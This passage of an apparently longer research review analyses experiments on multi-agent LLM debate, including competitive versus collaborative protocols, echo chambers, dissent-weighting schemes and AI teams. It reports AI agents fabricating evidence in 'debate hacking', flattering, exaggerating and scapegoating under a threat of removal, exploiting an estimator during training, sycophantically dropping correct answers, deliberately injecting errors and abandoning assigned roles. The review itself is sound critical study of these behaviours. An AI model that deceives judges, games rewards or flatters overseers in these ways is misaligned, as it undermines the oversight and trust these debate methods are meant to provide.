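| Debaters (the first model also judges) | Collaborating | Seeking consensus | Competing | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 | 81.0 |
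| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 | 77.3 |

Collaboration beat consensus-seeking by 0.6 to 2.6 points for every pair, and competition did far worse than either. Competition fell to 24.9 in a single run with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as the second debater and GPT-4o-mini as judge. Collaboration scored 82.1 with the same pair, about the same as GPT-4o-mini alone (82.2).

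### How the debaters behaved

Chen and colleagues call the behavior of the competing debaters "debate hacking". Some debaters made up evidence by misreading the requirements. In a debate about a mathematics problem, one argued that "including the cost of the scooter is unnecessary". Others described a response as "fundamentally flawed" with more confidence than their evidence justified, or steered the discussion toward side issues. A separate model checked the debaters' claims about responses where the initial verdicts differed. Competitive debates had the largest share of claims that the material contradicted, and collaborative debates had the largest share of supported claims.

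Consensus-seeking debaters failed in a different way. They settled most of their disagreements, but whether they reached the right verdict had little to do with which of them had been right. A strong model that treated a weaker partner's opinion as correct could give up its own better answer. The experiments with identical agents also found this loss of correct dissent, which here occurred between two different models.

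Chen and colleagues also tested Liang and colleagues' design, in which one debater is told to disagree. Its F2 scores ranged from 32.1 to 68.8 across six pairings, and it scored below both collaborative and consensus-seeking debate in all of them. It scored higher than the competitive version in the three pairings that GPT-4o-mini judged and lower in the three that Llama judged. Chen and colleagues classify the design as competitive, but in its original form both debaters aimed to find the correct answer. Telling one debater to disagree may therefore be enough to produce low scores, even when neither debater wants to win.

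### What the F2 score rewards

A judge that called every response faulty would have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 62%. Its F2 score would be 89, higher than the average score of any debate in the experiment. So a protocol can raise its F2 score just by making the judge say "error" more often.

The published scores can be used to check how much this matters. Chen and colleagues also report F1, which weights precision and recall equally, and for two of the tasks the number of responses each judge flagged can be calculated from the two scores. The table combines those tasks, writing mathematics problems and judging answerability, which together have 174 faulty and 106 sound responses. Each row covers one run.

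| Who decided | Faulty responses flagged | Sound responses flagged | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "error" | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 88% | 78% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama, collaborating | 95% | 85% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama, seeking consensus | 92% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama, competing | 51% | 38% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 70% | 30% | 70% |
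| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, collaborating | 84% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, seeking consensus | 78% | 53% | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, competing | 23% | 13% | 47% |

With GPT-4o-mini and Llama, the judge of a collaborative debate flagged nearly every response, and it flagged faulty ones only 10 percentage points more often than sound ones. Competition made the judge answer "no error" much more often, but the difference was then 13 points, so the judge was no worse at telling faulty responses from sound ones. The F2 score penalizes the extra "no error" answers severely, while accuracy penalizes them less.

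With DeepSeek-R1, competition does cause harm. The difference between faulty and sound responses was 28 points after collaboration but only 10 after competition, which fits the idea that a skilled debater can mislead a weaker judge. But the difference was 39 points when DeepSeek-R1 worked alone, so on these two tasks every form of debate with GPT-4o-mini was worse at distinguishing faulty from sound responses than the stronger model by itself.

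### Other differences between the protocols

Collaborating debaters debate only if their initial verdicts differ. If both answer "error", the procedure accepts that verdict and stops. Competing debaters argue over every response, so even when both have found an error, one must argue that there is none. The initial verdicts differed on roughly 25% to 40% of responses, depending on the pair, so the competitive judge received arguments for the opposite verdict on many responses that never reached the collaborative judge. This alone could explain much of the shift toward "no error".

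Chen and colleagues tested this by letting competing debaters skip the debate when they agreed. The competing debaters' scores rose but stayed below those of collaborative debate for every pair, even when the collaborating debaters had to debate every response. The skip rule therefore explains only part of the difference.

The rule has another consequence, which matters more for echo chambers than the scores do. If both debaters overlook the same error, they agree from the start, and collaborative debate confirms the mistake without discussion. In the socks-and-dishes problem, two collaborating copies that both got 120 would never debate. Competitive debate in its original form guarantees that one debater argues against a shared answer, though possibly with bad arguments.

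The collaborative prompt also contains three additions that have little to do with the objective. Debaters must quote the task (a program checks the quotations), state their confidence, and name one way their own argument might fail. With Llama as judge and GPT-4o-mini as its partner, removing all three lowered the collaborative F2 score from 86.2 to 85.6 in a single run. With the same pair and judge, consensus-seeking scored 85.5 and competition scored 80.2, so collaboration without the additions was practically tied with consensus-seeking.

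Despite their different names, both protocols give the debaters opposing positions. The collaborative prompt still assigns each debater a verdict to defend while the other defends the alternative, but it also calls for "collaborative truth-seeking" and instructs debaters to adopt valid points. The protocols differ in what a debater is supposed to do with its position, as well as in the skip rule and the additions above. This makes the comparison more relevant to objectives than a comparison between debate and a vote would be.

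Differences in computation don't explain the results. Collaborative debates used only about 15% more text than competitive ones, and a vote among many samples from both models leveled off at an F2 score of about 82, even with 28 model calls. Competitive debate's score depended far more on which model judged. In single runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, competitive debate scored 56.4 when GPT-4o-mini judged and 80.2 when Llama did, while collaborative debate scored 86.3 and 86.2 with the same judges.

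When both debaters and the judge were copies of GPT-4o-mini, collaborative debate scored 80.9 and competitive debate scored 61.2. A single copy scored 82.2, so changing the objective from competitive to collaborative raised the score, but not above that of one copy.

### Mathematics and harmful requests

Chen and colleagues also compared the protocols on mathematics and on harmful requests, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took the setup from Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025). *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* treats debate as one way to use more computation on a question, so debate can be compared with a single model that gets the same number of calls. The results below are for the largest number of calls, 16 for mathematics and 8 for harmful requests.

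| | School word problems, accuracy | AIME 2024, accuracy | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model alone | 90.8% | 13.3% | 15.3% |
| Collaborating | 90.6% | 20.0% | 0.3% |
| Seeking consensus | 87.8% | 6.7% | 23.2% |
| Competing | 56.4% | 3.3% | 30.3% |

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students with only 30 problems, collaboration solved six, the better single model four and competition one. With four calls instead of 16, competition solved five, more than any other method, and scored 88.4% on the word problems. Competition fell behind only in longer debates. If the debaters couldn't solve the problems, they would have failed in short debates too, so something about continuing to argue seems to hurt their performance. Chen and colleagues likewise found that competing debaters got worse at error detection with more rounds, while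 collaborating debaters were hardly affected.

The near-total success against harmful requests is the most striking figure in the table, but a system that refused every request would score zero, the best possible result. Interpreting the figure requires knowing how often the same debaters refuse harmless requests. Consensus-seeking debate did worse than Llama alone, possibly because the more compliant model persuaded the more careful one.

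### Experts who may change their minds

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the judge was often about as capable as the debaters. Jiang and colleagues tested much weaker judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The expert pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. From three sets of very difficult exam questions, they kept 620 on which the two experts disagreed and one was right.

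In the competitive version, each expert defended its own first answer for five turns and could not switch answers. In the collaborative version, which Jiang and colleagues call disagreement resolution, the experts looked for the premise or step their disagreement depended on, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. In a third condition, the judge read cases from two experts who never saw each other's arguments.

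| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| Competitive debate | 49.2% |
| Separate cases | 57.0% |
| Collaborative debate | 62.1% |

One of the two experts was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Judges did no better than that after competitive debate, and their accuracy was nearly eight points lower than when they had the experts' separate cases and no debate. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, debate raised accuracy by two points over separate cases. Their judge could not read the story but was otherwise capable, while these judges could read the whole question but lacked the expertise to evaluate the answers.

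The advantage of collaboration depended on both the experts and the judge. It was 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 as experts but only 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude. With GPT-4o and Claude, the weakest judge did 6.3 points better on average with collaboration, while stronger judges did about three points better with competitive debate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable judge can get useful information from a conflict that only confuses a weak one.

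The two protocols also differ in who decides the answer. Collaborating experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases that Jiang and colleagues checked, the judge nearly always accepted what they agreed on. The collaborative result therefore mostly measures how well two experts settle a question together, while the competitive result measures how well a weak judge chooses between them, so it isn't surprising that collaboration does better. Always trusting the stronger expert of each pair would have given 64.6%, slightly more than collaboration, but a judge would have to know which expert was stronger.

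The collaborative results also include the clearest case of an echo chamber among debaters told to seek the truth together. One expert started every debate with the right answer. Since the experts almost always agreed at the end and the judge accepted their answer, an accuracy of 62% means that more than a third of the debates ended with both experts agreeing on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. On the hardest set of questions, it happened to GPT-4o and Claude about six times out of ten. GPT-4o changed its answer especially readily, adopting its partner's in 86% of its turns. In 36% of its turns, it gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

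Giving agents the shared objective of finding the truth therefore doesn't protect correct dissent, even when the agents run on different models. In this experiment, competitive debate kept the right answer in front of the judge to the end because no agent was allowed to abandon it, but the judge couldn't tell it was right.

### The Hunger Game Debate

In Chen's and Jiang's experiments, every debate was between two fixed answers. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (September 2025), Ma, Ma and colleagues let agents propose whatever they liked and varied how much depended on winning. Their main group was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, all among the strongest models of mid-2025. In the competitive version, the researchers told the agents that the discussion was a zero-sum game with only one winner and that the loser "will be removed from the platform", but also that completing the task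 came first. In the ordinary version, the same models debated without this threat.

Ma and colleagues define over-competition by four kinds of language, which a separate model rated in every answer:

- Puffery is exaggerated praise for one's own proposal that nobody could verify.
- An incendiary tone uses fear, anger or urgency to persuade.
- Aggressiveness belittles opponents or their ideas without refuting them.
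- Sycophancy is excessive flattery of the judge or of other agents.

The over-competition score is the average of the four ratings. For tasks without a right answer, Ma and colleagues measured factuality instead of accuracy. A model extracted the factual claims from each answer, searched the web for evidence and scored each claim as false, partly true or true. They also measured topic shift, the share of cases in which the answers' similarity to the assigned topic changed significantly between rounds.

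| Task and condition | Accuracy or factuality | Topic shift | Over-competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions, ordinary debate | 0.24 | 14.7% | 0.07 |
| Search questions, competitive | 0.20 | 30.0% | 0.19 |
| Search questions, competitive with fair judge | 0.10 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Research proposals, ordinary debate | 0.28 | 25.4% | 0.25 |
| Research proposals, competitive | 0.10 | 17.5% | 1.15 |
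| Research proposals, competitive with fair judge | 0.21 | 5.4% | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays, ordinary debate | 0.50 | 14.7% | 0.27 |
| Persuasive essays, competitive | 0.26 | 80.7% | 1.18 |
| Persuasive essays, competitive with fair judge | 0.36 | 9.1% | 0.71 |

On the search questions, which have known answers, the threat changed the agents' behavior only slightly, and accuracy fell by four percentage points. On the open-ended tasks, over-competition rose more than fourfold and factuality fell by about half or more. Part of the fall in factuality is probably due to overlap between the two measures, since an agent that praises its own proposal in unverifiable terms will also score badly for factuality. Topic shift rose on two tasks and fell on the third.

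The models reacted differently to the instruction to compete. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 boasted the most, while Claude Opus 4 became the most incendiary. In a group of ten models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1, ChatGPT-4o and Kimi K2 changed less under the same pressure. Results from one pair of debaters therefore may not apply to another.

Ma and colleagues then added a judge that commented publicly after every round. A fair judge scored the proposals on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, and gave advice. Its feedback lowered over-competition on all three tasks and raised factuality on the two open-ended ones, but accuracy on the search questions fell from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suspect that the judge made the agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that such searches need. If so, the feedback that reduced over-competition also removed some useful variety,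 much as a push for consensus would.

When a biased judge praised one agent whatever it proposed, the agents flattered more, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. Their language became less aggressive and incendiary than without a judge, although o3 and Grok 4 boasted slightly more. Competing agents thus adapt to whatever seems to win approval. Carro and colleagues similarly found that debaters often switch to the side they expect the judge to favor.

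In another version, the agents voted after each round on whose proposal was worst, and the loser left the debate. Over-competition fell in this version too. But over the rounds, the agents' explanations of their votes contained more open ambition and more scapegoating (criticizing a rival to save oneself). In the essay debates, the scapegoating score rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third.

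The threat of removal makes it hard to isolate the effect of competition. A model may treat such a prompt as a request to act out a dramatic contest, and a milder instruction to find the best answer before the others do might have had little effect. The study also doesn't measure how often all the agents agreed on a wrong answer, so it can't show whether competition made this less common. If it did, that benefit would still have to outweigh the drawback the study found.

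### When competition helps

These results seem to contradict the experiments with hidden stories, in which opposed debaters made judges much more accurate. The conflict arises partly because Khan and colleagues compared debate with a judge who couldn't read the story, while Chen and colleagues compared it with a model that had all the information. By Chen's standard, Khan's debates failed too, because a model that could read the story did better on its own. In both cases, competitive debate passed on only part of what the debaters could have told the judge. Partial information greatly helps a judge who knows nothing about the story, but competing arguments are more likely to hurt than help a judge who already has all the information.

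The judge's ability to verify arguments also matters. A program can confirm that a quotation from a story is real, so the judge only has to decide which answer it supports. In Jiang's experiment, a debater's argument might depend on a step in graduate-level physics, and a weak judge can't tell a valid step from an invalid one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may surpass their supervisors in ways other than having read more. A judge who is less able than the debaters needs a different kind of help from one who only has less information, and Jiang's results suggest that competition provides less of it.

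The structure of the task could also favor one protocol. Khan's debaters argued for two specific answers, and each could look for passages that supported its own. In error detection, one side can prove its case with a single good example of an error. The other side has to defend the absence of any error, which no quotation can prove, so its best strategy is to cast doubt on the examples. Competition gives a debater a reason to do this even when it has found an error itself. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that the judge's access to information matters too, since debate helped mainly when the judge couldn't see the article. But no experiment here varies the task and the judge's access separately while keeping the models and prompts the same.

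Nearly all of this evidence comes from debaters that were told to compete or collaborate, not trained to. Training could make competition work better or worse. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, training debaters to win made the judge more accurate. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found the opposite in prover-estimator debate, in which one agent breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Theory predicts honest behavior in this game, but their trained agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled on messages that carried no information. A reward that favors honesty in theory may therefore fail to produce it, because the training algorithm can't reinforce an honest strategy until it finds one.

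## Experiments with dissenting agents and unequal rewards

Agents can disagree while all working toward the right answer, rather than trying to defeat one another. A designer can make one agent harder to persuade, give more influence to an agent that predicts its peers' mistakes, or weight the training reward differently for each agent. These designs are meant to protect a correct dissenter without rewarding any agent for defending a wrong answer.

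*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) gives a reason to try dissenting agents. In its debates on logic problems, groups seldom overturned a wrong consensus, but these reversals were more strongly linked to accuracy than any other change of position. That is nearly true by definition, since a group that replaces a shared error with the right answer gains as much accuracy as it can. The study also found that weaker models often couldn't tell good opinions from bad ones, and a dissenter can't help a group that doesn't recognize a good argument.

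Some designs impose opposing views only at the start of the debate. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), several evaluators start from different views on whether a summary is faithful to its source, then debate to reach a conclusion.

### Measuring excessive agreement

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, call an agent sycophantic if it puts harmony ahead of its task, for example by giving up a right answer to match a peer. To measure the harm from sycophancy, they look at debates that start with the agents disagreeing and at least one of them right. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of these debates that end with at least one agent wrong.

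Suppose 100 debates begin this way, and 40 end with all agents right, 35 with all agents on the same wrong answer, and 25 still split. The collapse rate is 60% because it counts deadlocks as well as echo chambers, although some agents in the 25 split debates may still hold the right answer. Two agents that never change their minds would have a collapse rate of 100%, even though neither persuaded the other.

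Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, read the debates and rate from 0 to 100 how far each agent merely echoed its peers. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned right answers during a disagreement. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents lose right answers through superficial agreement. But the two measures overlap, because they instructed the rater to look for answers that changed to match a peer's, which is also how a debater usually loses a right answer. Agents would probably have switched some of these answers even without peers, since Hao and colleagues found that agents change many answers when they reconsider alone.

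### Mixing agreeable and stubborn agents

Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts to vary how readily agents agree. The prompts range from one describing a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to one describing a "peacemaker", which seeks harmony even if that makes its answers less accurate. They tried every pairing of prompts in two-agent debates, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

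| Debaters | No added prompt | Worst pairing | Best pairing | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen and Llama | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% | 85.5% |

The worst pairings generally had very agreeable debaters. Yao and colleagues recommend pairing a peacemaker with a troublemaker, so that one agent keeps disagreeing while the other can still accept a better answer. When two agents disagree and revise at the same time, two peacemakers may swap answers, while two troublemakers stay split. A troublemaker and a peacemaker will settle on the troublemaker's answer, but that helps only if the troublemaker is right or the peacemaker gives in only to good arguments. If both agents are copies of one model, the designer can't know which copy should be the troublemaker.

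The results support this recommendation only weakly. For the two Qwen agents, the best pairing answered only three more of the 1,221 questions correctly than the debate without added prompts, and a gain that small could easily be luck when it is the best of 45 settings. Qwen and Llama did best on these questions when both were troublemakers. The choice of prompts mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst pairings for Qwen and Llama differed by 5.9 points. The experiment is better evidence that making every agent agreeable does harm than that a mixture is ideal.

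None of the pairings in the table matched the better model working alone. Adding a judge helped more than adjusting the debaters' personalities. Yao and colleagues also ran Liang and colleagues' design with Qwen as the judge, and that design beat the standard procedure for all seven teams on both tests. For Qwen and Llama on CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 86.5%. Li and colleagues had found the opposite with mostly smaller models, so the benefit may depend on a capable judge. Making the judge more or less agreeable had little effect.

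Adding a third copy of Qwen to the debate also raised the MMLU-Pro score from 66.6% to 72.1% and cut the collapse rate from 62.7% to 31.7%. Two agents have no majority to break a tie, so much of the apparent collapse in two-agent debates may be deadlock.

### Where the dissenter's answer appears

A dissenter's influence also depends on where its answer appears in the other agents' prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, ran one round of debate among ten agents and changed only the order of the answers. When they used the answer key to put right answers last, accuracy rose over ordinary debate by as much as 24.4 points, from 65.2% to 89.6%, for a small DeepSeek reasoning model on questions about geometric shapes. GPT-4o-mini gained 3 to 4 points on the shape questions and on logic puzzles, but did not improve on mathematics.

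The correct answer isn't known in practice, so Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the answer with the most support last. Across nine models and three tasks, this raised accuracy by 0 to 9.6 points over ordinary debate. It beat a majority vote on independent answers in 21 of 27 comparisons, a better record than most forms of debate have. But it gives the best position to the majority rather than the dissenter, so a mistake shared by most agents gains extra influence.

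Zhang and colleagues then tested how many late answers it takes to reverse a debate. For each of three questions, they collected 40 right and 40 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B. They showed the model all 40 answers of one kind and gradually added opposing ones after them. About 20 later answers were enough to change the outcome half the time, and the later answers had more influence whether or not they were right. A designer could give a lone dissenter more influence by putting its answer last, but this would also give more influence to a dissenter that is wrong.

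### Giving influence to agents that predict their peers

Choi and colleagues assumed that every answer counts equally when they proved that debate leaves the expected belief unchanged. In *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this result by weighting the answers unequally. Their method, AceMAD, assumes that an agent who knows the truth can also predict the mistake the other agents will make, while those agents expect everyone to agree.

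In each round, every agent writes an argument. Before it sees its peers' new arguments, it also privately reports two sets of probabilities, its own belief in each answer and its prediction of the other agents' average belief. A program scores the prediction with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

S = 1 − Σ (predicted probability − actual average)²,

where the sum runs over the possible answers. A perfect prediction scores 1. The program then multiplies the agent's weight by e^(2S), so good predictors gain influence from round to round. At the end, it multiplies each agent's belief by the square of its weight, adds up the results for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

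Suppose five agents debate the socks-and-dishes problem. Four assign 90% probability to the wrong answer, 120, and one assigns 90% to 180. The dissenter predicts that no other agent will give its answer, while the other four each predict that all five will answer 120.

| | Own belief in 180 | Predicted average of the others | Actual average of the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenter | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
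| Each of the other four | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.92 |

The actual average for a majority agent is 0.3 because its four peers include the dissenter: (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.3. Its prediction is off by 0.2 for each of the two answers, so its score is 1 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.92. The dissenter's weight therefore grows each round by a factor of e^0.16, or about 1.17, relative to each of the others. The dissenter outweighs the other four agents once the square of its relative weight exceeds 4. If beliefs and predictions stay the same, the square is 2.6 after three rounds, so the group still answers 120. After five rounds it is 5.0, and the group answers 180.

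Suppose instead that the four agents believe the answer is 180 and the dissenter wrongly believes it is 120. If the dissenter again expects to be outvoted and the others expect no dissent, the scores are the same as before, and after five rounds the group switches from the right answer to the wrong one. The score measures how well an agent predicts its peers, not whether its own answer is correct. AceMAD helps only if correct dissenters predict the majority's view better than mistaken dissenters do.

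Liu and colleagues prove that AceMAD moves the group toward the truth, but they assume this advantage in the proof. They assume that the agent with the right answer predicts the others perfectly on average, that the others do not, and that the gap in their scores lasts through every round. The last assumption is doubtful because agents read the dissenter's argument after the first round. If the majority agents in the example then predict 0.3 instead of 0.1, they also score 1, and the dissenter gains no further influence.

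The experiment also builds part of the assumption into the prompts. Four of the five agents are "generalists", who are told to trust common knowledge and consensus. The fifth is a "skeptic", a mild devil's advocate that looks for misconceptions and logical traps and suspects that the majority might be wrong. Every agent also reads that generalists might fall for common misconceptions and is instructed to predict these errors. The skeptic therefore has reason to expect the majority to be wrong even when it doesn't know the answer.

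Liu and colleagues tested AceMAD on questions, drawn from six collections, that a single agent got right less than 40% of the time. In a first comparison on these questions, a vote among five agents scored 14.0% and standard debate 22.1%. The table shows the averages from the main comparison, which includes AceMAD.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20.1% | 52.8% |
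| Majority vote | 19.0% | 43.3% |
| Standard debate | 28.6% | 47.5% |
| AceMAD, two rounds | 39.0% | 62.7% |
| AceMAD, three rounds | 43.3% | 60.6% |
| AceMAD, five rounds | 40.8% | 53.0% |

The published average for GPT-4o-mini after three rounds is 49.9%, but the six scores behind it average 43.3%, which is still 14.7 points above standard debate. However, the results vary widely with the number of rounds. On medical exam questions, AceMAD with Qwen scored 69.7% after two rounds and 27.1% after three.

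Selecting questions that a single agent usually gets wrong favors any method that strengthens a minority, because the majority is then usually wrong. On the full versions of two of the collections, where the majority is right more often, AceMAD led standard debate by about 4 points. It therefore did no net harm on ordinary questions, although it may have overturned some correct majorities.

It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the skeptic and how much from the weighting. When Liu and colleagues based the weights on each agent's confidence in its own answer, GPT-4o-mini scored 34.0%, so predicting peers seems to help. But their version with equal weights has the same scores as standard debate, so it doesn't show what a skeptic achieves without extra influence. The weighting works too slowly to explain the whole gain. Even if all five agents in the example were completely certain,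 the dissenter would need three rounds to outweigh the others, yet AceMAD was already 10 points ahead of standard debate after two rounds. Some of that lead probably came from the skeptic persuading its peers, or from majorities that were less united than the theory assumes.

### Training rewards with different weights

AceMAD changes how much each agent's answer counts, but it doesn't train the agents. Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, trained debaters with a method called UDPO, in which the reward for agent i is

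αᵢ × stability + βᵢ × agreement + γᵢ × confidence + λᵢ × correctness.

Stability is high when agents rarely change their answers. Agreement is the share of agent pairs that give the same answer, averaged over all rounds. Confidence is high when the final answers match and the result doesn't depend on any single agent. Correctness is 1 if the majority's final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

The weights α, β, γ and λ differ between agents. Agents that wavered most in a warm-up phase receive more reward for stability, agreement and confidence, while steadier agents receive relatively more for correctness. But the program computes all four quantities for the group as a whole, so no agent gains when another fails.

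The table applies these formulas to three possible debates among five agents over five rounds.

| Course of the debate | Stability | Agreement | Confidence | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five wrong from start to finish | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four wrong and one right from start to finish | 1 | 0.6 | Below 0.67 | 0 |
| Four wrong at first, all right from the first round on | 0.8 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |

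If all four weights equal 1, correcting the error earns 3.73 and a unanimous error earns 3, so the agents still have an incentive to find the right answer. But when a correct dissenter can't convince the majority, the reward encourages an echo chamber, because every agent, including the dissenter, earns more if the dissenter gives in.

Tang and colleagues chose these rewards because disagreement and changes of mind are signs of a failed debate. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, their measure of the group's uncertainty averaged 0.67 in failed debates and 0.09 in successful ones. High uncertainty is a useful warning sign, but this difference doesn't show that disagreement causes failure. Hard questions make agents more likely both to be wrong and to disagree, and the questions stay just as hard when the agents are made to agree.

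Judging by the same figures, many of these failures were probably not echo chambers. The uncertainty measure averages three components, and two of them are zero when all agents end with the same answer, so such a debate can score at most one third. The failed debates averaged 0.67, so at most about half of them can have ended with all agents agreeing on a wrong answer. But a warning system based on disagreement would miss unanimous errors, which Batra and colleagues found more common after debate than after revising alone.

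Training with UDPO raised the accuracy of five agents from 68.4% to 92.3% on GSM8K, from 71.8% to 88.7% on TruthfulQA and from 75.4% to 91.5% on CommonsenseQA. The better of two other training methods reached 75.8% on GSM8K. Removing any one of the rewards for stability, agreement and confidence lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 4.1 to 7.5 points, so each seems to help. But in their main comparison, Tang and colleagues never remove the reward for correctness or use it alone, so training on right answers may account for much of the gain. The rewards for agreement may be safe only alongside the reward for correctness, which can't be given on questions whose answers nobody can check.

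### When a debater insists on a wrong answer

A stubborn agent can seriously reduce the other agents' accuracy if it is wrong. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Llama-3.1-70B debate hard math problems with a third agent. The table shows the final accuracy of the agents that were trying to answer correctly.

| Third agent | Final accuracy |
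|---|---|
| Another copy of Llama | 42% |
| A different model, gpt-oss-120B, answering honestly | 71% |
| gpt-oss-120B, insisting on a wrong answer | 22% |

The two Llama copies scored 20 points lower when debating with the insistent agent than in a debate among copies only. The drop from 71% to 22% is larger, but the 71% seems to include gpt-oss's own answers, so it overstates how much an honest partner improved the Llama copies.

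Stronger models were better at resisting wrong answers, though not on every subject. Nilayam and colleagues took questions that all the honest agents had initially answered correctly and measured how often at least one of them ended up wrong. For Llama, this share rose from 13.6% to 30.8% on mathematics problems when a copy of the model insisted on a wrong answer. For GPT-4.1 in the same situation, it hardly changed on mathematics (8.7% to 9.1%) but rose from 0.4% to 7.3% on science questions.

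These agents were told to defend a false answer without checking it, so they are a more extreme case than a skeptic who looks for real mistakes. But a skeptic who finds no mistake and objects anyway will also argue against a right answer. The damage then probably depends on how easily the other agents give in.

UDPO doesn't fully protect a group against an agent that deliberately introduces subtle errors. When Tang and colleagues had one of five agents do this on GSM8K, accuracy fell by 13.5 points in standard debate and 12.7 points after UDPO training. On the other two tests, UDPO roughly halved the drop in accuracy.

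### Agents that drop their assigned role

An assigned dissenter may also stop dissenting. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied conversations between a customer agent and a seller agent about booking a hotel room, buying a car or negotiating a supply contract. Each agent had private instructions and its own measure of success. Their interests differed but were not fully opposed, since a more expensive room could benefit both the guest and the hotel.

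In some conversations, one agent abandoned its role and took on its partner's. For example, a customer agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package to the real hotel agent, which accepted it. GPT-4o checked the completed conversations for such lapses and agreed with human reviewers in 91.1% of a sample. Lapses occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model. Reasoning models averaged 32.8%, only slightly below the 37.7% for other models, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Customers dropped their role more often than sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more examples of models speaking for a business than for a customer.

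Clearer role instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, even with a prompt stating that the customer agent represented "the customer's interests only". Requiring replies in a fixed structure lowered the rate to 9%. Deal completion, the usual measure of success, would not have revealed the problem, because 93% of all conversations ended in a deal.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents typically dropped their role after seven or more turns. Most debate experiments last two to five rounds, so they may end before the problem appears. This matters more when agents work together for hours, because a critic could gradually become another supporter. Researchers who assign opposing roles should check that the agents still follow them at the end.

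### Critique and responsibility in a team

Larger teams can also fail because no member takes responsibility for a problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to one agent and to a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model from Anthropic. The team members shared one goal. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting the first target meant catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

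Teams usually made less safe choices than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap did not grow consistently with capability. On a second job, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

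Having agents critique one another's work did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing each other and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety didn't close the gap either. The most reliable approach was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for the team. Naming a safety lead without the document helped with most models in the sepsis task, but the effect was uneven.

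The proposed explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it less often than single agents did. In the sepsis task, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. The safety lead worked mostly by restoring these behaviors, whereas the document seemed to make the programmers more cautious without increasing testing. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

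The agents were choosing between two goals that could not both be satisfied, which is a different failure from agreeing on a wrong answer, but it still bears on how to organize dissent. The safety lead shared the team's goal and had nothing to gain from a colleague's failure. It also had a specific problem to look for and the power to act on what it found, which an ordinary reviewer or a debater told to disagree may lack. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may respond differently.

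## Experiments that vary the models or the evidence instead of the objective

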